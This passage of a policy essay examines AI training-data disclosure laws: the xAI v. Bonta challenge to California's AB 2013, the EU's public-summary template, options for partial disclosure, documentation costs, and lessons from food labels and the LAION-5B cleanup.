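xAI argues that consumers want to know how well a model performs and lack the expertise to judge it by its data, so disclosure would benefit only competitors. This leaves out nearly everyone else who might use the information. Researchers, regulators and publishers' lawyers do have the expertise, and they can read a summary on other people's behalf. The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed in support of California, adds two more groups that might use the information, parents choosing a chatbot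 for their children and companies that could be liable for a product they buy.

But these people gain only if the summary contains something they can use. A page like OpenAI's is good evidence that AB 2013 destroys no trade secrets, and also fairly good evidence that it informs nobody. Accepting less detail makes the law easier for California to defend as harmless but harder to defend as useful.

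### *xAI v. Bonta*

xAI sued Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order suspending enforcement against it until the case is decided. To get one, it had to show that it would probably win. California replied that xAI had no standing to sue because nobody had threatened it. Judge Jesus Bernal disagreed, partly because the state would not rule out taking action, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports. The state's justice department had also asked for money to monitor and enforce the law.

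xAI's claim about trade secrets relies on the Fifth Amendment, under which the government may not take private property for public use without paying for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about test data for pesticides, the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property. Whether disclosing it was a taking depended largely on whether the company could reasonably have expected confidentiality when it handed over the data. xAI began developing models in spring 2023, before anyone had introduced AB 2013, and the law reaches back to models released since 2022. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, thinks this retroactive reach could strengthen xAI's claim. It does less for Grok-3 and Grok-4, which xAI released after the governor had signed the law.

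xAI also cites *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law on tobacco ingredients. This is an interesting precedent because Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology compare AB 2013 to an ingredient label. The Massachusetts law required a list of every additive in each brand. American food labels are gentler, since a manufacturer can group its flavourings under a phrase such as "natural flavors" and keep the recipe to itself. AB 2013 is closer to the food label as long as California accepts general categories. If the state began to demand the name of every dataset, the tobacco case would fit better.

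Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) quotes him as accepting that facts about datasets could "hypothetically" be trade secrets. xAI failed because it had described the industry rather than its own datasets and methods. According to PPC Land, xAI conceded in its complaint that many AI companies' datasets overlap, and never alleged that it had a dataset others lacked, an unusual quantity of data or a distinctive way of cleaning it.

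Courts routinely let parties file trade secrets under seal, so a company can describe a secret to the judge in order to protect it without revealing it to the public. xAI could have named one source that its rivals didn't use. California argued on appeal that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI had not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

xAI came closer to winning on free speech. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and the outcome depends largely on which of three tests a court applies:

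- Under strict scrutiny, the state needs a compelling reason and a law tightly fitted to it.
- Under intermediate scrutiny, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary.
- Under the most lenient test, named after the case *Zauderer*, the state can generally require a business to disclose uncontroversial facts if this is not unduly burdensome.

xAI argued for strict scrutiny. It pointed out that the law exempts systems for security, aviation and defence, which it considers a way of favouring some viewpoints, and it accused California of trying to influence what models say by exposing supposedly biased data. Bernal found nothing in the statute to support the accusation. The phrase about biased data that xAI quoted came from a labour federation that had supported the bill. In extracts published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training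 Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he treats the summaries as commercial speech, because they inform people who are choosing a product, and applies intermediate scrutiny. He thought it "strains credulity" that no consumer could make use of them.

Yet he also wrote that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on this point. Further evidence might show that high-level summaries do little to help consumers make decisions, or that the law requires more than it needs to. Reading the summaries posted so far could provide some of that evidence.

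xAI's remaining claim was that the law is too vague to obey. The statute doesn't define "dataset", and xAI complained that it could not tell whether a high-level summary should be 100 words or 100 pages. Bernal replied that the twelve topics make the duty clearer and that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty. He left open whether data used in "development", another word in the statute, goes beyond data used in training. xAI has a point about length, though a few pages of official guidance would answer much of this complaint.

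xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, Popular AI reports. It's a fair question, since the twelve topics are only a minimum. The court had published no decision by 28 November. It is considering only whether to suspend enforcement for now. The rest of the case is on hold, and developers must comply in the meantime.

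The court's reasoning may matter more than which side wins. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a ruling based on strict scrutiny could endanger nearly any law that makes companies disclose facts, while a ruling on trade secrets or vagueness would threaten fewer of them. California wants a more lenient test, and so does the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports relaxed review for laws that give people accurate information about commercial products.

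On 9 November, the same court allowed California to require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked the state's rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. A company's training data seems closer to its own emissions than to its forecasts of risk, so the ruling is mildly encouraging for AB 2013, although emissions figures are not usually trade secrets.

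### How secrecy shaped the two laws

AB 2013 became less demanding as it went through the legislature. An earlier version required developers to provide "a description" of their datasets, while the final text requires only "a high-level summary". Concerns about secrecy could explain this change, but so could a wish to spare developers work. The legislature did not let developers withhold a fact by showing that it is secret.

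A later Californian law, SB 53, takes the opposite approach by letting developers of the most advanced models remove trade secrets from the safety disclosures they publish. They must describe and justify what they removed, as far as the secret allows, and keep the full text for five years. Sokhansanj calls such provisions a "safety valve" that makes a claim of taking less likely to succeed. They can also be better for readers, because a regulator who sees a blacked-out line knows where to ask, whereas a vague sentence doesn't show that anything is missing. Developers may black out too much, so somebody has to be able to check what they removed.

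The EU's rules give the public less detail than regulators can obtain. The preamble to the AI Act asks for a public summary that is broad in scope rather than technically detailed, and that takes trade secrets into account. This is why the Commission's template asks for much less about licensed and private data than about scraped data. The AI Office can request fuller documentation, which officials must keep confidential.

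This arrangement spares the Commission from arguing with every developer about every fact. But it also lets a company with ordinary private datasets and no secret to protect withhold their names on the same terms as one that has found something remarkable. xAI had to show an American judge what it stood to lose, and failed because it was not specific, whereas developers filling in the European template do not have to show that disclosure would harm them.

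### Informing a forum without informing rivals

The table shows what each forum would lose under five ways of giving an account to some people and not others, compared with publishing a full account immediately.

| Arrangement | Regulator | Court | Rights holder or person in the data | Downstream developer | Researchers and press |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish totals and categories only | The detail needed to check a claim | Evidence about a particular work | Any answer about their own work or data | Error rates for the kinds of data it needs | Anything they could measure |
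| Publish everything after two years | The chance to act early | Little, if it can order earlier disclosure | Two years | The account at the time it chooses a model | The chance to warn people early |
| File with a regulator in confidence | Little | Little, if it can order production | Direct access, so they must rely on the regulator | Whatever the regulator keeps to itself | Whatever the regulator keeps to itself |
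| Let vetted auditors inspect | Whatever the auditors don't report | Little, if the auditors can testify | Answers to questions the auditors weren't asked | Whatever the auditors leave out | The chance to repeat the audit |
| Answer queries about single works | An overview of the data | An overview, and how the developer got its copy | Works they don't think to ask about | An overview of the data | An overview of the data |

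Totals protect secrets less well when a developer updates them. Suppose a developer reports 12 trillion tokens in March, announces a licence with a newspaper archive in June, and reports 12.4 trillion in September. If nothing else changed, a rival can work out that the archive supplied about 400 billion tokens. Reporting only Europe's top range, "more than 10 trillion", would hide this from everyone, including the rival.

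Delaying disclosure works well for facts that go out of date. xAI released Grok-1 in November 2023 and three successors by July 2025, so an account of Grok-1 published after two years would have described a model three generations old. But a good data source may be used to train every later model, and its name would still be useful to a rival. Delay also harms rights holders more than the table suggests. American copyright law gives them three years to sue, and although many courts count from when the owner discovers the copying, few owners would want to depend on that.

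Confidential filing protects trade secrets best, but it is useful only if someone reads the file. Outsiders can't tell whether the AI Office's follow-up questions to developers are adequate. Accounts of labellers' pay should stay public so that the labellers can contest them. For other information, a regulator can publish what it asked and whether the answers were satisfactory without revealing the secret itself.

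Something like inspection by auditors already happens in lawsuits. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, for example, the plaintiffs' representatives had to inspect the data on a secured computer with no internet connection. xAI cites the order protecting that data as proof that courts regard such information as secret, but the order is equally good proof that outsiders can examine a secret without passing it to competitors. Outside a lawsuit, much depends on who appoints the auditors, because a developer that appoints its own can choose people who won't examine the data closely.

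A rival could use queries to reconstruct much of the source list that a developer had refused to publish, by asking about one page from each of 5,000 websites. Requiring proof of ownership, as AB 412 would have done, prevents most of this.

These arrangements can be combined, because different people want different facts. A rival would most like to know the proportions and the filter settings, but these don't help a photographer looking for her picture. A developer can give them to a regulator in confidence, answer the photographer's query, and publish the names of the public datasets it used. The full list of scraped websites is harder to handle, because rivals and website owners both want it. Answering each owner separately would help those who ask, but most would not know they had a reason to ask.

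### Privacy and dangerous material

Some good reasons for withholding information have nothing to do with competition, such as protecting the privacy of people in the data. Publishing a web dataset in full would expose the job-seeker's CV to many more people, and even a table of links would help strangers find it. Privacy is a serious objection to releasing data or long lists of web addresses, but curators can still report that a dataset contains CVs, roughly how many, and what they did about them. A developer also shouldn't cite the job-seeker's privacy as a reason to refuse her an answer once she has shown who she is.

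Developers sometimes treat other people's personal data as their own secret. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), by CAIDP, a campaign group that supports the law, objects that xAI is claiming secrecy for personal data and copyrighted works that it obtained from others. This slightly misstates xAI's motion, which concerns facts about its datasets. But a company's interest in hiding its collection can still conflict with the interests of the people whose data it contains.

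Illegal material calls for more secrecy than private information does. When a researcher found images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, publishing the links would have shown offenders where to find them. The right recipients were the police, child-protection organisations and anyone who already had a copy of the dataset. LAION later compared its links with lists of digital fingerprints from child-protection organisations, removed the matches and released a cleaned version in 2024. A curator in this position can publish the number of images found and removed without identifying any of them.

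Links can also be dangerous when the material behind them was originally harmless. If a website in a widely used table of links has closed, someone can buy its address and put false or malicious content there for developers to download. A curator can guard against this by publishing a fingerprint of each original file so that users can discard any file that has changed, although they will also lose some pages that changed for innocent reasons.

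The hardest case is material that a developer removes because it could help someone make a weapon. A detailed list of the removed papers would show that person what to read. But CAIDP argues that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against misuse in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that without transparency nobody can tell whether a developer has done it. Both concerns are valid, and a public summary can't address both. A few cleared specialists could inspect the filter, test what got through it, and publish only whether it worked.

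## What does disclosure cost, and does it change what developers do?

A developer with no trade secrets still has to pay people to document its data. Amy Heger and colleagues interviewed 14 machine-learning practitioners at a large international technology company about this work, using the questions from Gebru and colleagues' datasheets. Than (2022) summarises the findings in *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*. The practitioners readily said that documentation preserves what colleagues know when they leave, helps new staff settle in, and lets one team find data that another has already collected. But without a requirement or enough time, they wrote only what they needed for their own immediate use, and scattered it across slide decks, wikis and code repositories.

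They also didn't know who would read the datasheet, so most wrote for themselves or for a colleague much like them. If they couldn't answer a question on it, they wouldn't go out of their way to find out, partly because the people who knew were often software engineers who had produced the data earlier. They resisted questions about misuse, saying it depended on future users' intentions.

Fourteen people at one company are a small sample, but the complaint is common. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) cites a study in which 45 practitioners from 28 organisations named documentation as one of the biggest challenges in deploying machine learning.

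The dataset creators whom Orr and Crawford interviewed mostly worked in very small teams, on work with little prestige. They were under pressure from conference deadlines, limited funding and rivals with similar ideas. One team, filming people as they assembled IKEA furniture, had wanted as many women as men. It ran short of time and money and kept everything it had filmed, so men were overrepresented. Reporting that imbalance takes one sentence, but correcting it would have meant filming more people or discarding footage. Another team that combined existing datasets didn't check them for bias because most had already been published. Much of the work of honest disclosure is in checking the data, which takes far more effort than writing the account.

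The Google team spent 20 hours on its Data Card. At that rate, documenting the roughly 32,000 datasets that users add to Hugging Face every month would take about 4,000 people working full-time. Documenting the hundred most downloaded datasets would take one person about a year. It therefore makes sense to ask for more documentation as a dataset gains users, and to pay somebody to write it. Than suggests a specialist trained in library or information science.

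### Records that nobody kept

Developers can't recover a fact that nobody recorded, however much they spend. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group in San Francisco, made this argument against AB 412, the failed Californian bill on membership queries. Its letter of 1 June (EFF, 2026) addresses a version that would have made developers compile and keep a list of the copyrighted works they had trained on.

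Suppose a developer has scraped a million photographs from a sharing site and wants to list those registered with the US Copyright Office. The files don't include registration status, and the office offers no way to search its records in bulk. Photographers can register pictures in groups with little information about each one, and an owner may register a picture after the developer has finished searching. In an article that Techdirt republished as *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026), EFF's Joe Mullin adds that software companies can register code without showing it to the public. He concludes that AB 412 demanded information that "often does not exist".

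This is a convincing argument against the list, but a week after the letter, the bill's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, accepted amendments that removed the list. In the hearing transcript, CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection* (2026), the chair explains that rights holders would send queries instead. Rights holders would supply the registration number, so the developer would no longer have to work out which of its million photographs were registered.

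The developer would still have to find the owner's picture in its data. Tim Friedlander, whose association of voice actors co-sponsored the bill, told the hearing that the aerospace industry tracks billions of parts over the life of an aircraft. The comparison is a little unfair, because a manufacturer can number a part before fitting it, whereas pictures on the web have no serial numbers. The comparison works better for future datasets, since a developer can log the address and date of each file when downloading it.

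Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, testified that software for finding near-identical files dates from 1993 and that storage companies sell it today. Adam Eisgrau of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, replied that a digital fingerprint loose enough to recognise an altered copy will also match some unrelated works, and that no single system handles text, pictures, sound and video. Both seem to be right, but an illustrator would probably still prefer an answer with a few errors to no answer. A law could penalise developers for failing to search properly rather than for each wrong match.

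The amended bill had a different weakness, because a developer could have made owners' requests easier to answer by deleting its data after training. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, developers would have had to search the datasets and records they maintained, and to keep each owner's request for five years after withdrawing the model. The provisions the committee lists include no duty to keep the training data itself.

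### Small developers

Chudi Iregbulem, the founder of a music app called Beatmatch, told the June hearing that AB 412 would force a team of three to document every song its 10,000 users had ever played, look up the owners and notify them all. Most of this burden came from the version of the bill with the list. Beatmatch also may not have counted as generative AI under the bill, because it recommends songs and doesn't make them. But Iregbulem also objected to the cost of asking a lawyer whether the law applied, and an exemption doesn't remove that cost if the people it covers can't tell that they're exempt.

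EFF worried about non-profits, open-source projects and hobbyists who adapt existing models, because the May amendments exempted only universities and governments. It thought large companies could at least afford to try to comply. An opponent quoted in the newsletter post *standing strong* likewise thought that large companies could easily pay to trace their training data, while smaller ones might have to leave the market.

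This worry makes economic sense. If a query system costs $200,000 to build, a company with sales of $10 billion will hardly notice, but a three-person startup may have to give up hiring a fourth person. The bill partly addressed the objection by exempting models trained only on free public datasets, which small developers can most easily afford. The host of a public dataset could also run one search tool for all its users.

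Filling in a form is much cheaper than running a query system, and the small and publicly funded developers behind the best European summaries evidently managed to fill one in. They may have found it easier because they had planned to be open and had kept the records.

### When silence is cheaper

A truthful disclosure can also give someone evidence for a lawsuit. Shen and colleagues argue that developers may rationally prefer to break a transparency law if obeying it would expose them to a larger copyright or privacy claim. The penalty for breaking California's transparency law, AB 2013, is up to $2,500 per violation. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books came to about $3,000 per book.

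Suppose a developer trained on 20,000 books from a pirated library and would have to pay $3,000 for each, or $60 million, if the authors pursued it. The developer estimates a 50% chance of having to pay if it names the library and a 10% chance if it doesn't, so naming the library raises its expected payment from $6 million to $30 million. For silence to cost as much, the penalties for it would have to make up the $24 million difference. At $2,500 per violation, prosecutors would have to prove 9,600 violations, even if they were certain to catch the developer.

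They might manage that, because what counts as one violation of AB 2013 isn't settled. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under the state's consumer laws, counting each misleading communication about pelvic implants as a separate violation. A court could instead treat a vague web page as a single violation. Developers can't know until somebody brings a case, and so far the low estimate has probably looked more realistic.

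European regulators could fine a company with $10 billion in annual turnover up to $300 million over its public summary. Even a one in ten chance of the maximum fine would cost the company $30 million on average, more than the $24 million it would save by leaving out the library.

EFF denies that a lack of information keeps copyright owners out of court. It counts more than 100 American copyright suits against AI companies, and notes that courts have sometimes made assumptions against a company when its training data was unclear. EFF is probably right about newspapers and film studios. But an owner who sues over a similar-looking picture must usually show that the defendant had access to the original, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee explains. A famous artist can point to how widely the work has circulated, while an unknown illustrator may have no way to show access without first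 suing for the data. The suits that disclosure makes possible would therefore come largely from little-known artists.

Whether those suits are a cost to society depends on who should win them. If a company copied the work unlawfully, its payment to the illustrator is compensation she was owed. If the courts decide that the training was lawful, the company will have spent money defending itself needlessly. For this reason, EFF wanted California to wait for the courts to rule. It also argued that federal copyright law overrides the bill. The committee thought a direct conflict unlikely, since the bill neither restricted training nor required payment for it, but was unsure whether a court would find the bill an obstacle to the federal law's purposes.

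Legislators could raise the penalty for failing to disclose a fault, or reduce the damages for a developer that reports one before anybody sues. Without such a change, a company's lawyers have good reason to recommend the vaguest disclosure the law allows. Orr and Crawford found lawyers similarly limiting the release of datasets. Google's legal department would not let the C4 team publish its dataset, but did let it publish instructions for rebuilding it from public sources.

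### LAION-5B

LAION, a German non-profit, released LAION-5B in 2022 so that researchers outside the largest companies could study models trained on billions of images. For each image, it published a link, a caption and a software estimate of how likely the image was to be unsafe. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory used those estimates to pick out suspicious entries, and had those entries compared with databases of known child abuse images. He reported 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside organisations had confirmed 1,008. LAION took the dataset offline that December and reissued it in August 2024 without 2,236 links that child-protection organisations had helped it identify, some of which were probably already dead.

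The reissued dataset has about 5.5 billion entries, so LAION removed roughly one link in 2.5 million. A random sample of 0.1%, the size Hong and colleagues used for CommonPool, would have contained about two of the removed links. Thiel needed the whole list, and the published safety scores helped him search it. On this evidence, the correction was possible because the whole list was public, and neither a public summary nor a modest sample would have been enough.

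The other reading is that LAION suffered for being open. It released its work freely and became known for the images of child abuse in its data, while companies that had scraped the same web in private avoided comparable scrutiny. A former Google employee told Orr and Crawford that the company would "never" release its own scrape, and people at private companies were generally reluctant to be interviewed. A curator who saw this could reasonably decide to publish less.

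Both readings are correct, but the second is a poor argument for secrecy. The images would have been in the dataset whether or not Thiel found them, and the children pictured benefited somewhat from their removal, even though existing copies remained in use. LAION was also partly at fault, since it could have sought the same comparison before releasing the dataset. The unfairness is that developers with closed datasets did not face the same scrutiny. A law could require them to let a child-protection organisation run the same check, and to publish how many images it found. Under the European template, they need only describe in general terms how they avoided or removed illegal content. Regulators could also treat a curator that publishes its data and promptly corrects a fault more leniently than one whose fault is revealed by a leak.

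### Lessons from food labels

Supporters of dataset documentation often compare it to the nutrition label on a packet of food. Shen and colleagues looked at how American food labels have worked, and the record is discouraging. In random samples in 1994, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for food labels, later stopped checking labels by random sampling. From 1998 to 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels, in a market with hundreds of thousands of claims on packets.

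The 48% figure covers only two vitamins, not the whole label. Vitamin C also breaks down in storage, so some of the errors may have been innocent. But an agency can't tell which errors were innocent if it stops sampling.

Competitors have filled only part of the gap. In 2014 the Supreme Court let the juice maker POM Wonderful sue Coca-Cola over a "pomegranate blueberry" drink that was 0.3% pomegranate juice. A jury later found for Coca-Cola. By then, regulators had also pursued POM over its own health claims. AI companies may be even less keen to challenge one another's disclosures if they have all scraped the same websites.

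A labelling rule can change behaviour in the wrong direction, as happened with sesame. Since 2023 American food companies have had to declare sesame as a major allergen. A bakery that uses sesame in some products has to clean its equipment thoroughly to keep traces out of the others. Some companies found it easier to add a little sesame to everything and put it on the label, which left people with the allergy fewer foods they could eat.

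A developer is unlikely to add copyrighted books to its data just to declare them. But truthfully answering "yes, our data may include personal information" takes almost no work, while a reliable "no" requires careful filtering. If the law penalises a false "no" and attaches no consequence to "yes", developers have a reason to say yes and filter less. If they also had to report how much personal information remains, those that had removed most of it would at least get some credit.

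The comparison with food holds in other ways. The producer writes the label, the buyer can rarely check it, and the agency has more labels than its inspectors can check. But anyone can send a tin of soup to a laboratory, whereas testing a model reveals little about what it was trained on, so false disclosures about data are harder to catch. On the other hand, there are far fewer models than foods. The AI Accountability Lab's lists of published and missing European summaries contain about 126 entries in total, few enough for a small staff to read every one.

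A food label also protects its reader, because she is the one who will eat the food. But a job-seeker whose CV is in a training set may never use the model. If she reads that it was trained on personal information and chooses another chatbot, her CV remains in the training set.

### When disclosure has worked

Research on other mandatory disclosures raises similar doubts. Shen and colleagues cite the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, who argue that most people neither understand nor use the information such laws produce. An American taking out a home loan could receive 50 different disclosure forms, which did not stop predatory lending. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil are more hopeful. They examined 18 disclosure policies and concluded that disclosure works if it changes what readers do and their choices give the disclosing company a reason to change.

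Disclosure seems to have changed what food manufacturers do in the case of trans fat. American food labels have had to state the amount since 2006, and many manufacturers changed their recipes. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that trans fat levels in the blood of white adults fell by 58% between 2000 and 2009. Lawsuits and local bans helped, so the fall wasn't all due to the label. But the label had one purpose and gave one number, in the same place on every packet, and shoppers who disliked the number could easily buy another product.

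The table applies five conditions for effective disclosure, drawn mainly from Shen and colleagues, to the two laws on training data.

| Condition | California's AB 2013 | European public summary |
|---|---|---|
| A clear purpose | Several: informed buying, less bias, privacy, copyright | Mainly to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights |
| A standard form | None | The Commission's template |
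| An agency with staff | None named | The AI Office, though its capacity to check summaries is unproven |
| Intermediaries who read the documents | Journalists, lawyers and researchers, with little detail to work on | The same groups, with somewhat more detail |
| Alternatives for buyers | Few | Few |

California's legislators had several purposes in mind, and the list of twelve topics touches on all of them without giving enough detail for any. The lack of a standard form makes this worse, because companies' answers are hard to compare when each uses its own words. The same problem had already arisen in the state with privacy disclosures that lacked a common format, which critics called "functionally useless".

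An agency needs enough staff to check whether a disclosure is true as well as whether it exists. California's privacy agency has taken action against data brokers that failed to register, but a missing registration is easy to prove. Even the FDA, which employs many scientists, couldn't keep up with checking food labels, and few agencies have as much expertise in AI as the FDA has in food.

Enforcing disclosure can also take staff away from more serious problems. Daniel Ho, one of Shen's co-authors, studied more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in American cities and counties that post hygiene grades. He found that New York inspectors spent time on grade disputes that they could have spent on the worst kitchens. A regulator that checks every entry in every summary could likewise miss a developer with a pirated library.

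Intermediaries matter because hardly anyone else will read the documents. A complete account of a large dataset would overwhelm an ordinary customer, but a journalist can find a troubling line in it. The AI Accountability Lab does something similar by grading the European summaries and showing which companies are vague.

Buyers who object to a developer's training data can switch only if a rival uses different data, and nearly every developer of language models trains on the open web. Buyers of image generators have slightly more choice, since Bria says it uses only licensed pictures. So far, there is much better evidence that the laws have changed what developers publish than that they have changed what developers train on. This isn't surprising as long as developers lose few customers by disclosing practices their rivals share.
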